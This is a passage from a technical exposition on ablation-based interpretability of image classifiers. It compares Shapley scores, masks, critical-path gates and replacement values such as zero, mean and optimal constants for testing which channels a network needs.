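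The formula describes restoring channels one at a time, starting with every channel overridden. The Shapley value of $c$ is the change in accuracy when $c$ is restored, averaged over all possible orders. The values of all the channels add up to the accuracy of the intact network minus the accuracy with every channel overridden.

Two channels can be restored in only two orders. Against the weak rival from earlier, either channel alone gives the right label, so the first one restored raises accuracy from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each channel gets a value of ½. Against the strong rival, the label is right only with both channels, so the first adds nothing and the second adds 1. Each channel again gets ½.

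| Case | Neither | Only $a$ | Only the other | Both | Value of each channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak rival | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Strong rival | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Suppressed rival | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Cancelling pair | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The Shapley value gives credit to redundant channels, which removing one channel at a time misses, and to channels that only suppress a rival class. But it can't distinguish two channels that are each sufficient from two that are each necessary. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the separate accuracies that went into the average.

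Ghorbani and Zou mention the case in the last row as a reason for considering many contexts. Accuracy is high when both channels are present or both are absent, and low when only one is present. Restoring a channel therefore changes accuracy by −1 if it is restored first and by +1 if it is restored second, so its average effect is zero. Yet removing either channel from the intact network lowers accuracy by 1. A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of *Neuron Shapley* made the general point that a channel with a value of zero may still play a significant part, even though a channel that never has any effect also gets a value of zero.

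### Thirty filters in Inception-v3

Ghorbani and Zou applied the method to Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 17,216 filters. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its average over validation images. Removing the 10 filters that the method ranked highest lowered overall accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. They report that with the top 30 removed, the network did no better than guessing. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

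Most of those filters are probably general-purpose. The 100 filters with the highest values tend to be in the early layers, and those Ghorbani and Zou visualised respond to patterns such as vertical stripes or white against black. Every later layer depends on such signals, so a set that is necessary for recognising black widows could consist entirely of filters that the network also needs for recognising pandas and violins.

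To find filters for a single class, they used class accuracy as $v$ and left out the 20% of filters (about 3,400) that contributed most to overall accuracy. For each of the four classes they show (carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell), removing the top 40 remaining filters greatly reduced accuracy on the class but left overall accuracy intact. These filters were more common in the deeper layers. One of the zebra filters responds to diagonal stripes, and one of the dumbbell filters responds to people with bare arms, presumably because dumbbells often appear with someone lifting them.

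Overall accuracy would hardly change if removing the police van filters also ruined recognition of "ambulance". Leaving out the 3,400 most generally useful filters also makes the police van filters look more separate from the rest of the network than they are. The class surely needs many of those 3,400 too, since removing 30 of the most valuable ones is enough to destroy recognition of every class.

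The clearest results are for the carousel class. Removing the 10 filters ranked highest by the Shapley method lowered accuracy to 20%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. When filters were ranked by neuron conductance, a method based on integrated gradients, accuracy fell only to 64% and 40%. A reviewer had complained that the submitted paper used 25,000 images for the Shapley method and only 100 for conductance. The published version used 25 for each method in the carousel comparison. If the test also used about 25 carousel images, each one accounts for about four percentage points of accuracy, but the 44-point gap after removing 10 filters is still large.

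Adding up every term of the formula is impossible with 17,216 filters, so Ghorbani and Zou sampled random orders. They removed filters one by one in each order, stopped once accuracy fell below a fixed level, and treated the effects of the remaining filters as zero. This cut the computation by nearly a factor of ten, which suggests that random removals usually ruin a network after roughly a tenth of its filters are gone. If so, nearly all of a filter's value comes from contexts in which most of the network is intact. Although the formula gives small and large kept sets equal weight, in practice a high value is evidence that the network needs a filter, but provides little evidence about whether a small set containing it would be enough.

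### Masks for one layer and one photograph

A mask is a list of multipliers, one per channel, where 1 leaves the channel unchanged and 0 removes it. An optimiser can't easily search through lists of zeros and ones, so researchers let the multipliers take values in between and adjust them using the gradient.

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, did this mainly for regions of a photograph, but they also applied it to the 528 channels of one layer in GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. For a given photograph and a chosen number of channels $a$, they looked for the mask $m$ that maximises

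$$z_t(m\odot h)-\lambda\,\lVert \mathrm{sort}(m)-r_a\rVert^2$$

Here $z_t$ is the logit of class $t$, $h$ holds the layer's outputs and $m\odot h$ multiplies each channel by its mask value. The list $r_a$ contains $528-a$ zeros followed by $a$ ones. Sorting the mask before comparing it with this list pushes $a$ of the mask values towards 1 and the rest towards 0, without fixing in advance which ones. They repeated the search for 21 sizes from 1 to 528 and reported the smallest size at which the logit was at least as high as in the intact network.

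This is a search for a sufficient set under the preservation test. Fong and colleagues also describe a deletion version, which looks for the channels or regions whose removal lowers the logit most, and a hybrid of the two. They used only the preservation version for channels, so we don't know whether the network needs the channels they found.

The sets are often tiny. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi's *Supplementary Materials* show the first 42 validation photographs, with counts ranging from 1 channel to 100, and 1 is the most common. But the class names printed beside the photographs seem to be mixed up. The captions mention snakes, an abacus and a baseball player, while the names include "chain mail" and "cash machine". If the search also used those names, it was maximising the logit of a class the photograph doesn't show. Such a logit starts low, so a single channel could easily match it.

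Fong and colleagues went from single photographs to whole classes by averaging the masks over all validation images of a class and taking the channel with the highest average. They visualised two of these channels and judged them highly specific to their classes, but did not test removing them or keeping only them. An averaged mask may work for none of the photographs it was averaged over. In the earlier example of underside and web photographs, channels $a$ and $b$ would each get 0.5, and keeping only one would fail on half of the photographs.

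### Critical paths through the whole network

Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, put a multiplier, which they call a control gate, on the channels of every layer at once. For each photograph they adjusted the gates $\lambda_c$ to minimise

$$-\sum_t p_t\log q_t+0.05\sum_c\lambda_c$$

where $p_t$ is the intact network's probability for class $t$ and $q_t$ is the probability with the gates in place. The first term is lowest when the two sets of probabilities agree, and the second pushes the gates towards zero. All gates start at 1, and the search runs for 30 steps. It aims to reproduce the network's answer, including a wrong one, so it never uses the correct label.

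On ImageNet with VGG-16, the gates stayed open on an average of 13.5% of the channels. Accuracy was 70.79%, exactly the same as in the intact network, because Wang and colleagues accepted only gates that left the label unchanged. If they found none for a photograph, they reset every gate to 1. The procedure did not fix accuracy by the more lenient top-5 measure, which fell only from 89.99% to 88.54%.

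Wang and colleagues compared this with removing channels in order of the size of their weights or activations, 2% at a time, until the label changed. Those searches kept about 89% of the channels. The comparison overstates the advantage of the gates, because the simpler searches stop at the first failure, while the gates can recover from one. The gates can also rise as high as 10, which Wang and colleagues allowed to compensate for the signal lost from the closed channels. Open channels can therefore be amplified, whereas a preservation test would leave them unchanged.

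They also returned to the intact network and silenced the 1% of each photograph's open channels with the highest gate values. Accuracy fell by almost 34 points. Silencing all the open channels brought it close to zero. If the gates covered VGG-16's 4,224 convolutional channels, as they covered AlexNet's convolutional channels in a supplement by Wang and colleagues, the 1% amounts to about six channels per photograph. These channels were chosen separately for each photograph, so the experiment doesn't identify a single set that a class depends on.

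Later work chose the paths differently. Khakzar and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, selected neurons by their contributions to the network's response and reported that the resulting paths correspond to important features of the input. *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes paths for whole classes of CIFAR-10. It treats the path for one class, with 10% of the network kept, as a separate, much smaller network for that task. This smaller network can work even if the full network did not rely on the same channels.

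### A classifier that the intact network doesn't use

A search for a small set of channels that works on its own can succeed with channels that hardly affect the intact network. Suppose three channels are active on a black widow photograph. Channel $a$ adds 5 to the black widow logit, channel $d$ adds 0.3 to the same logit, and channel $e$ adds 2 to the logit of the only rival class.

| Channels kept | Black widow | Rival | Label |
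|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 5.3 | 2 | right |
| All but $d$ | 5 | 2 | right |
| All but $a$ | 0.3 | 2 | wrong |
| Only $d$ | 0.3 | 0 | right |

The intact network gets 94% of the black widow logit from $a$ and doesn't need $d$. But $\{d\}$ passes the preservation test, because removing $e$ has suppressed the rival. A search that checks only for the right label therefore doesn't favor $\{a\}$ over $\{d\}$.

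Fong and colleagues set a stricter target, requiring the logit to match its original value. This helps because $d$ can't reach that value with a multiplier of at most 1. But with gates that go up to 10, $d$ alone can produce a margin of 3, close to the intact network's 3.3, and so almost the same probabilities. Wang and colleagues' penalty on large gates would favour $a$, since a gate of about 0.7 on $a$ has the same effect. In a network with thousands of channels and a search of 30 steps, the penalty isn't guaranteed to always lead the search to the channels that the intact network relies on.

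Searching for filters to remove can change what a network recognises, as experiments on ResNet-50 show directly. Shah and colleagues used their scores to correct single mistakes, such as a ballpoint pen that the network had labelled "keyboard". Removing three filters corrected that label. They report that they could correct every misclassified ImageNet validation photograph in this way, one at a time, with a median loss of at most 0.2 points in overall accuracy. The correction can't explain how the intact network recognises the pen, because the network recognises it only after the removal.

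One useful control would be to run the same search with a wrong target. If an optimiser can find 20 channels that make the network label a panda "black widow", then finding 20 that do so for a spider means much less. A second control is to test the set on photographs that were not used in the search. The most direct check is to remove the found channels from the intact network, because $d$ would fail it. Wang and colleagues' channels passed this check, so the channels with the highest gates are probably ones the network was using.

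### Whether two searches find the same channels

The four main searches have different aims, so they could disagree even if each worked perfectly.

| Search | Where it looks | What it scores | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | All layers of ResNet-50 | Margin on one photograph | A score per filter |
| Ghorbani and Zou | All layers of Inception-v3 | Accuracy, overall or on one class | A score per filter |
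| Fong and colleagues | One layer of GoogLeNet | Logit of one class on one photograph | A mask |
| Wang and colleagues | All layers of VGG-16 | All the probabilities on one photograph | Gates from 0 to 10 |

Even one search, repeated on the same network with the same aim, may not return the same set. Suppose 12 channels in a layer are interchangeable, and the network recognises a black widow whenever at least six of them are intact. Any six form a smallest sufficient set, and there are

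$$\binom{12}{6}=924$$

of them. Two searches that each return one at random will agree on only three channels on average. The smallest necessary sets have seven channels, because removing seven leaves five, and there are 792 of those. A paper that reported "the six black widow channels" would be describing one of 924 equally good answers.

A scoring method has an advantage here because each channel has exactly one Shapley value. Ghorbani and Zou estimated the values for a small network in two ways and got almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.988. But the values don't always determine a single set. The 12 interchangeable channels all have the same value, so small sampling errors would decide which six rank highest.

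Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, adapted six pretrained classifier networks to predict people's ratings of how authentic AI-generated images are. They kept each pretrained network fixed and trained a small new output stage for it ten times, then produced heatmaps of the image regions that most influenced each prediction. Several of the networks predicted the ratings about equally well. Heatmaps from the same pretrained network usually resembled one another, but agreement between different networks was generally weak.

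This evidence is only indirectly relevant to sets of channels because it concerns image regions. Two different networks may use different regions, in which case both heatmaps could be right. The ten repeats also shared the same fixed layers, which probably made them agree more than ten networks trained from scratch would. It is still true for channels that good predictions don't reveal which information a network used. The interchangeable channels are a more direct reason for caution about sets of channels within one network.

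Researchers could measure the problem by running a search many times from different starting points and reporting how much the sets overlap. If the overlap rule holds, a channel missing from any of the sufficient sets isn't necessary. A channel that appears in all of a hundred sets may still be dispensable, because the search may tend to select it for other reasons, but it is a good candidate for a removal test.

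### Channels that lower a rival or register an absence

The choice of score determines whether a search can find channels that help by lowering another class's logit. In the earlier example of the suppressed rival, the black widow logit is $3a$ and the rival's is $5-4c$. Fong and colleagues' search would return $\{a\}$, because $a$ alone keeps the black widow logit at 3, even though the rival's logit is then higher, at 5. COAR predicts the margin, which is $3a+4c-5$, so it would score $c$ at 4 and $a$ at 3. The Shapley value based on accuracy is the same for both channels.

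Both scoring methods also give negative scores to harmful channels, such as the three filters behind the "keyboard" mistake. Ghorbani and Zou found others in a network that classifies faces by gender. Removing the filters with the most negative scores raised the network's accuracy on Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%.

Some channels suppress a rival class by responding to what is missing. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a channel encodes the absence of something if adding that thing to the image lowers the channel's activation. A network can build an absence-encoding channel by combining a negative weight from a channel that detects the thing with a positive input from elsewhere that keeps the absence-encoding channel active when the thing isn't there.

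To see how common this is in ImageNet classifiers, Hesse and colleagues took each channel in the last layer before the class scores and found the 100 images that activated it most. They pasted a small patch into a random corner of each image and measured the activation again. Some patches were random, some came from images that activate the channel strongly, and some from images that activate it least.

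| Patch | Average activation, VGG-19 | Average activation, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

In ResNet-50, pasting in the least activating patches cut the average by more than 80%, while random patches cut it by about 10%. Pasting in an unrelated patch therefore explains little of the drop, and the content of the least activating patches actively suppressed the channels. A vision transformer showed the same pattern with a smaller difference.

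Hesse and colleagues then looked at which patches suppress the channels that matter most to particular classes in ResNet-50. The patches often came from closely related classes. For example, a channel that responds to border collies is suppressed by patches showing a Leonberger, another large, long-haired dog. They give three such channels as examples and describe the pattern as recurring, but they did not count how often it occurs. These examples are much weaker evidence of the purpose of suppression than the patch experiment is of how widespread it is.

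Measuring accuracy on one class can miss a channel that keeps other classes from being mistaken for it. Suppose a border collie channel has the output $\max(0,\,p-q)$, where $p$ comes from a channel that responds to long black-and-white fur and $q$ from one that responds to a Leonberger's muzzle. A border collie gives $p=3$ and $q=0$, so the output is 3. A Leonberger gives $p=2$ and $q=2$, so the output is 0. Setting $q$ to zero doesn't change the output for the border collie, so accuracy on border collies stays the same. But the output for the Leonberger rises to 2, and the network may label it a border collie.

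By the usual measure, $q$ is irrelevant to the class "border collie", even though the network relies on it to avoid classifying other dogs as border collies. A retention test that keeps only the channels active on border collies would discard $q$, and the network would then misclassify the Leonbergers as border collies. Counting false positives would reveal this, as would a search that scores the network on both breeds. The result also depends on replacing $q$ with zero, its normal value on a border collie. If the researcher replaced $q$ with its average over all photographs, it would be slightly active on every border collie and would lower the channel's output there too.

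## What takes the place of a removed channel

The choice between zero and the average in the border collie example comes up in every experiment described so far. The next layer still multiplies its weights by whatever number replaces a removed channel's output, so the researcher has to choose that number, and the choice affects accuracy.

Bau et al. and Morcos et al. replaced the removed channel's output with zero. Ghorbani and Zou used the channel's average over a set of images. Another option is the channel's output on a different photograph, drawn at random. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) proposed a fourth option, the constant that changes the network's predictions least. They call all four "total" ablations because the replacement doesn't depend on the photograph under test. Adding random noise to the channel is only a partial ablation, since some of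 the original signal gets through.

### A channel that is always on

If a channel outputs 5.0 on most photographs and 5.2 on black widows, only the difference of 0.2 gives later layers information about the class. If the channel's weight in the next layer is 1, setting its output to zero lowers that layer's input by about 5, which is 25 times that difference.

Suppose a filter in the next layer adds this channel to a second channel, subtracts 5 and applies the ReLU. The second channel outputs 3 on black widows and 1 on pandas.

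| Value of the first channel | Filter's output on a panda | Filter's output on a black widow | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact (5.0 or 5.2) | 1.0 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all photographs (5.0) | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Average over black widows (5.2) | 1.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

The second channel accounts for 2.0 of the original difference and the first for 0.2. Replacing the first channel with its overall average removes only that 0.2. Replacing it with zero pushes the filter below its threshold on both photographs, which also removes the second channel's signal. The first channel then appears responsible for the whole 2.2, even though it mostly just keeps the filter above its threshold.

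Testing pandas as an off-target class may not reveal that this channel isn't a real spider detector. If later layers use the channel only to recognise black widows, removing it will sharply reduce accuracy on black widows but not on pandas, just as removing a real spider detector would.

An average can also mislead by making a channel look less important than it is. If the average comes from black widow photographs alone, the channel keeps its usual output on a typical black widow, so removing it seems harmless even though it no longer carries any information to later layers. In the extreme case, if every channel in the last block were replaced with its average over black widow photographs, the network would classify every picture the same way, probably as "black widow", and would score 100% on the class. The average therefore has to come from photographs of all the classes.

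### A channel that is usually off

For a channel that outputs 0 on 95% of photographs and 4 on the other 5%, zero is a more natural replacement value than the average. Setting the channel to zero changes nothing on 95% of photographs. The average is 0.2, which the channel never outputs, and using it adds a faint trace of the channel's pattern to every photograph.

The small average values add up when a researcher replaces many channels. Among 922 channels like this one, about 46 are active on an ordinary photograph, and their outputs total about 184. Replacing all 922 outputs with their averages gives the same total but spreads it across every channel, as if the photograph contained weak evidence of 922 patterns at once. That combination is unlikely to have occurred in training. Replacing the outputs with zeros represents a photograph that contains none of the patterns.

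Morcos and colleagues removed more and more channels from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, setting them either to zero or to their averages, calculated separately for each position in the grid. Zero did significantly less damage, so they used it in all their other experiments. They also warn that fixing a channel at a value it rarely takes would probably hurt performance badly. That could explain their result if most of the channels were usually off, because the average would then be the rarer value.

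### The constant that does least harm

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement value can hurt a network: deletion, which removes the information the component carried about the input, and what they call spoofing, which introduces false information. A spoofed network may treat the input as a different one, or it may receive a contradictory mixture unlike anything in training and produce incoherent activity in later layers. In the example of the channel that is always on, deletion causes damage of 0.2 and spoofing accounts for the rest of the damage from zeroing.

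Any value that ignores the input deletes the same information. If one such value does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from spoofing. Li and Janson therefore look for the constant with the lowest loss:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_a(X),\,f(X)\big)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the intact network and $f_a$ is the same network with the component fixed at $a$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the predictions of $f_a$ are from those of $f$, not from the correct labels. In practice, $a$ starts at the component's average and is adjusted in small steps, following the gradient.

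Zero and the average are both constants, so neither can give a lower loss than $a^*$. A randomly drawn value cannot either, because its expected loss is an average of the losses of individual constants, and an average is never lower than the smallest value in it.

Li and Janson compared the replacements in GPT-2-small, a language model. In each test sentence, two people go somewhere and one gives the other something, and the model has to predict the recipient's name. They ablated attention heads and MLP blocks one at a time and measured the rise in loss. As a reference, they also replaced each component's value with the value it takes when the names in the sentence are swapped for random ones, which leaves most of the sentence's content in place.

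| Replacement | Damage relative to the best constant, median component | Rank correlation with the changed-names reference |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 times | 0.590 |
| Value on another sentence | 5.6 times | 0.828 |
| Average | 3.0 times | 0.825 |
| Best constant | 1 | 0.907 |

For the median component, at least 89% of the damage from zeroing was spoofing. This is a lower bound because even the best constant may cause a little spoofing. The last column matters more to a researcher choosing channels. If zeroing exaggerated every component's importance by the same factor, the ranking would stay the same, but a correlation of 0.59 means that zeroing ranks the components rather differently.

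We can't apply these numbers to channels in ResNet-50. An attention head's output can be positive or negative, and zero has no special meaning for it, but zero is the lowest possible value for a channel after a ReLU and often the most common. This may be why replacing with the average worked better than replacing with zero in GPT-2-small and worse in the CIFAR-10 networks. ResNet-50 also has channels after ReLUs, but how many of them are always on will vary by layer.

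*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a version of optimal ablation. It optimizes each constant for up to 1,000 steps on training examples, stopping early if the loss on separate validation examples stops improving, to guard against overfitting. It finds the constant for each component separately, then uses the constants together when searching for a circuit. But the constant that works best while all other components are intact may not work best when hundreds of them are removed. To replace 922 channels with the least harm, a researcher would have to optimize all 922 constants together.

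In a test of one class, the choice of photographs for the optimiser also matters. If they show only black widows, the best constant will be one that signals "black widow", and removing the channel will look harmless for the same reason as with the class average.

### Setting a filter's weights to zero

A researcher can override a channel's output directly, as Morcos and colleagues did, or set the weights of the filter that produces it to zero, as Shah and colleagues did to fit COAR. In a ResNet these are different interventions because batch normalisation follows the convolution. With all its weights at zero, the filter outputs 0 at every position. The normalisation step, with its stored mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and its learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$, turns that 0 into

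$$\gamma\,\frac{0-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta=\beta-\frac{\gamma\mu}{\sigma}$$

With $\mu=-2$, $\sigma=1$, $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the result is 2.5, which the ReLU does not change. Before the ReLU, the intact channel has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, so the removed channel stays two standard deviations above the intact channel's average at every position of every photograph. If the intact channel's values follow a bell curve, they get that high at only about 2% of positions.

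If $\mu$ is 2 instead of −2, the same calculation gives −1.5, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the channel is off. Zeroing the weights of a hundred filters will therefore turn some channels off and leave others stuck at constant positive values, which differ from channel to channel.

After the last convolution in each ResNet-50 block, the ReLU is applied only once the skip connection has been added, so a constant of −1.5 left after normalisation lowers the skip connection's value by 1.5. To make the convolutional branch contribute zero, the researcher also has to set $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to zero, or override the output after normalisation. Zhou and colleagues also removed channels by zeroing weights and biases. This gives an output of zero in the original AlexNet, which has no batch normalisation, but in their ResNet-18 it does so only if they zeroed the scale and shift too.

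In a remark headed "Ablation is not removal", Shah and colleagues say that zeroing weights or activations leaves a component in the network and systematically shifts its activations away from their usual distribution. COAR is meant to predict how that shift affects the output. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether a filter ends up at 0 or 2.5, as long as the same edit always has the same effect.

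The replacement value matters more if we read the "chain-link fence" result as evidence that the network needs the information in those eight channels. Some of the channels may have been stuck at a high value, which could have caused part of the drop in accuracy on fences. Accuracy on the other classes held up, which suggests that the constants didn't disrupt the network in general. But they could still have disrupted something that only fences depend on, like the filter in the panda example.

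Shah and colleagues tried halving activations instead of zeroing them in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. COAR's predictions correlated with the true margins at more than 0.75 for most of the removal sizes they tested, from 1% to 40% of the filters. The resulting scores were similar to those from zeroing and also predicted its effects.

This is good evidence that COAR works with more than one intervention, but little evidence about whether zero is a misleading value. Halving the channel that is always on gives 2.5 and 2.6. The next layer's input still drops by about 2.5, and half of the class difference remains. Shah and colleagues describe zeroing as the same operation with a factor of 0, which would mean that both interventions push a channel in the same direction and share the same bias. A comparison with averages would have been more informative.

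### Why keeping a few channels disrupts more

Preserving the top 102 of 1,024 channels overrides the other 922, so most of what the next layer receives is artificial.

Batch normalisation in the next layer makes this worse because it still uses the mean and standard deviation from training. For example, a filter in that layer might have a weighted sum that normally averages 20, with a standard deviation of 2, and every channel might contribute equally to that average.

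- **Removing 10% of the channels with zeros:** the sum averages about 18, one standard deviation below normal.
- **Keeping 10% and zeroing the rest:** the sum averages about 2, nine standard deviations below normal. Unless the learned shift is very large, the ReLU will turn this into zero on practically every photograph.

If a filter's sum normally averages −20, the same preservation test raises the sum to nine standard deviations above that average, and the filter responds strongly to everything. Later layers then receive very little information about the picture, even if the kept channels hold a lot of it.

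Replacing channels with their averages prevents this shift because the weighted sum is linear, so its own average stays at 20. It does weaken the signal. If all the channels vary independently and by the same amount, keeping 10% of them preserves 10% of the variance, and the standard deviation falls from 2 to about 0.63. Later layers then receive a faint signal within their usual input range, instead of no signal.

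Values from another photograph keep roughly the usual average and spread, but they also carry that photograph's content. If all 922 replacement values come from one panda photograph, only the 102 kept channels still hold values from the spider, and the network may well classify the image as a panda. This tests whether the kept channels can outweigh the others, which is harder than recognising a spider without them. Drawing each value from a different photograph avoids favouring the panda but produces a mixture that no real picture would.

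Shah and colleagues measured how larger removals affect accuracy. Zeroing a random 1% of filters lowered accuracy only slightly in the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, but zeroing 15% caused a significant drop in the ResNets. Their vision transformer was less affected. They chose 5% for the ImageNet networks partly because a larger removal could leave a network "no longer representative of the original model". Their removals were spread over every layer, so the percentages don't apply directly to a single layer, but a preservation test usually overrides at least 90% of a layer.

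### A head start for each class

In the last block, we can work out exactly what the replacement values do. If each channel outside the kept set $K$ has a constant average $r_c$ over its grid, the logit of class $t$ is

$$z_t=b_t+\sum_{c\in K}w_{t,c}\,a_c+\sum_{c\notin K}w_{t,c}\,r_c$$

The last sum is the same for every photograph, so the choice of replacement values adds a fixed amount, positive or negative, to each class's score. The contributions of the kept channels have to outweigh that amount.

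Setting removed channels to their averages instead of zero can remove a false positive without changing the kept channel. In the earlier example, a network called a panda a black widow. The one kept channel had a weight of 0.5 for black widow, and with every other channel at zero, a logit of 0.05 was the highest. Suppose that, at their averages, the removed channels add −0.1 to the logits of both spider classes and 0.3 to the logit of "fountain", more than to any other class. The panda's black widow logit is now −0.05, and the network labels the panda "fountain". On a real black widow, where the kept channel outputs 3, the black widow logit is 1.4, which is still the highest.

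The choice of replacement values can also make a good set of channels fail. If the averages alone put the score for "fountain" ahead by 2, the network would mislabel the black widow as well, and class accuracy could fall from 100% to zero.

Sorting all the photographs by their black widow logit avoids the problem at this depth. Changing the constants shifts every photograph's logit by the same amount, so the order stays the same. If the 50 black widows come first when the removed channels are set to zero, they also come first when those channels are set to their averages. In earlier blocks the order can change, because the altered values pass through further ReLUs.

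### Conclusions that hold for other values

A bad replacement value can ruin recognition by itself, so a fall in accuracy with one value is limited evidence that the network needs the channels. A result in which accuracy holds up is more conclusive. One constant that preserves recognition is enough to prove that the network can manage without the information in those channels. If $v_r(K)$ is accuracy with the set $K$ kept and constants $r$ in place of the rest, the stricter definitions are

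$$S\text{ is necessary if }\max_r v_r(N\setminus S)<\theta,\qquad K\text{ is sufficient if }\max_r v_r(K)\ge\theta$$

Here $v$ can't be class accuracy, because some set of constants will usually make the network predict "black widow" for every image. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem.

By this standard, Bau and colleagues' preservation test still counts as a success even though it used zeros, because trying averages as well could only have improved the best result. Their removal test is less conclusive, since another constant might have done less damage than zero.

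A researcher can't try every constant, but running each test with both zeros and averages takes little extra computation, and agreement between them makes it less likely that the result comes from the replacement value. For a removal test, the researcher can also check in advance whether the choice matters much. If the chosen channels are close to zero on nearly all photographs, their averages will be close to zero too, so the two replacements will be nearly the same. A channel whose average is many times its standard deviation, like the one that outputs 5.0 and 5.2, needs closer checking.

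Zero is worth keeping as one of the replacement values because it is simple, repeatable and identical for every channel. It requires no photographs, so nobody has to decide which ones to average over, and it can't introduce the class average. It also makes results easier to compare with earlier ones, and Shah and colleagues say they chose it because it is common in the literature. When the purpose is to edit a network, as in their work, any side effects of zeroing are part of the edit.

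Melander and colleagues describe "removing" and "retaining" channels but don't state in the text what value replaces a removed channel. They mention zero as the usual baseline for one of their contribution formulas, but the removal test may have used a different value. A reader would have to check their published code, which includes scripts to reproduce each figure. The replacement value matters most for their preservation results, where it fills most of the layer.

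Unusual activations probably don't explain why contribution modes did better than activation modes. If removed channels were set to zero, those in activation modes would usually have changed more, because they tend to have larger outputs. The unusual activations should then have reduced accuracy more under the activation ranking, yet Melander and colleagues had to remove fewer channels to destroy accuracy when they used the contribution ranking.

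Zeroing would, however, fit poorly with the way they ranked the channels. Integrated gradients measure the effect of a channel's change from its output on the baseline image. If a channel outputs 4.9 on the baseline image and 5.2 on a black widow, and the logit rises by 1 for each unit of output, the channel's contribution is 0.3. Setting it to zero lowers the logit by 5.2. Removing such a channel could therefore do great damage even if it ranked low. Replacing each channel with its baseline output would make the removal test match the ranking.

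## Backup channels, probes and retraining

Suppose removing 20 channels from a layer of 1,024 lowers accuracy on black widows from 80% to 10%, whether they are replaced with zeros or averages. The other 1,004 channels may still hold enough information to recognise the spider, but in a form the later layers can't use. A second training run might also produce a network with no channels like those 20. Measuring accuracy after removal can't test either possibility, so researchers have rebuilt missing channels from the rest of the layer, trained new classifiers on the remaining channels, and retrained whole networks under restrictions.

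### Rebuilding a channel from its neighbours

*Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (Safaai, Landau and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties that a single importance score combines. Task relevance is how closely a channel's output tracks the network's success. Local replaceability is how well the other channels in the same layer, its peers, can supply its output once it is removed.

They trained ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2, a compact network, five times each on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. To score relevance, they correlated each channel's average output with the margin across 5,000 training images and converted the correlation $\rho$ into

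$$I=-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-\rho^2)$$

This score measures relevance to the task in general. A channel that responds to a single class is inactive on 99% of the images, so it can explain little of the variation in the margin, even if its own class depends on it heavily.

Next they removed 2,720 channels one at a time, without retraining, and recorded how much the loss rose. They then put a rebuilt version of each channel in its place, a weighted sum of eight peers with weights fitted on training images:

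$$\hat h_c=\sum_{j=1}^{8}\beta_j h_j,\qquad \text{recovery}=\frac{L_{removed}-L_{rebuilt}}{L_{removed}-L_{intact}}$$

If the loss is 1.00 in the intact network, 1.10 without the channel and 1.03 with the rebuilt one, the recovery is 0.07/0.10, or 70%. This ratio means little when removing the channel barely raises the loss, so it was reported only above certain levels of damage.

| Removal raised the loss by more than | Rebuilding helped in | Median recovery |
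|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 80.8% of cases | 66.6% |
| 0.001 | 84.3% of cases | 68.7% |
| 0.005 | 89.9% of cases | 79.9% |

Channels whose removal hurts the network are therefore often replaceable. At the middle level, recovery correlated more strongly with how well a channel's peers could predict its output (rank correlation 0.42) than with the channel's relevance (0.23). Among channels of similar relevance, the correlation between predictability and recovery was still 0.22, and any remaining differences in relevance did not predict recovery. These correlations are modest, as Safaai and colleagues acknowledge.

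The experimenters do this rebuilding, in effect by putting a new filter where the old one was. The network doesn't do it on its own. Before the ReLU, a filter's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, so a weighted sum of eight filters' outputs equals the output of one new filter whose weights are the same weighted sum of the eight filters' weights. Removing the old filter still damages the network as trained, even if a substitute can undo most of the damage.

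The median of 68.7% may overstate how much information the peers carry about the missing channel. Replacing the channel with its own average might also have undone some of the damage, by keeping later layers in their usual range, but Safaai and colleagues don't describe such a comparison. They also measured channels before the ReLU, so the rebuilt channel may draw on negative values in its peers that the ReLU sets to zero before the next layer.

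Channels in the deepest layers tend to need more peers to substitute for them than channels near the input. Safaai and colleagues looked for the smallest group of peers that could predict each channel almost as well as all its peers together. In the layers nearest the input, one peer was enough for 28% to 48% of channels. In the deepest layers, 67% to 78% of channels reached the search's limit of ten peers. They call the single peers near-duplicates, which is too strong, because a peer that explained 19% of a channel's variation would count if all the peers together explained only 20%.

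Melander and colleagues used modes in which some channels probably carry overlapping information. Removing a mode's top channels may therefore remove a channel along with its best substitutes, which is a stricter test than removing that channel alone. This overlap could help explain why removing 2% of a layer can nearly eliminate recognition of a class, even though removing a single channel often has little effect.

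The lesion study measured loss over all 100 classes, so it doesn't show how often other channels can substitute for one that a single class depends on. Repeating the study with accuracy on one class would be straightforward. A researcher could remove the black widow channels from ResNet-50, rebuild each one from channels outside the set, and count how many of the 50 photographs the network again classifies correctly.

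### Later layers that compensate

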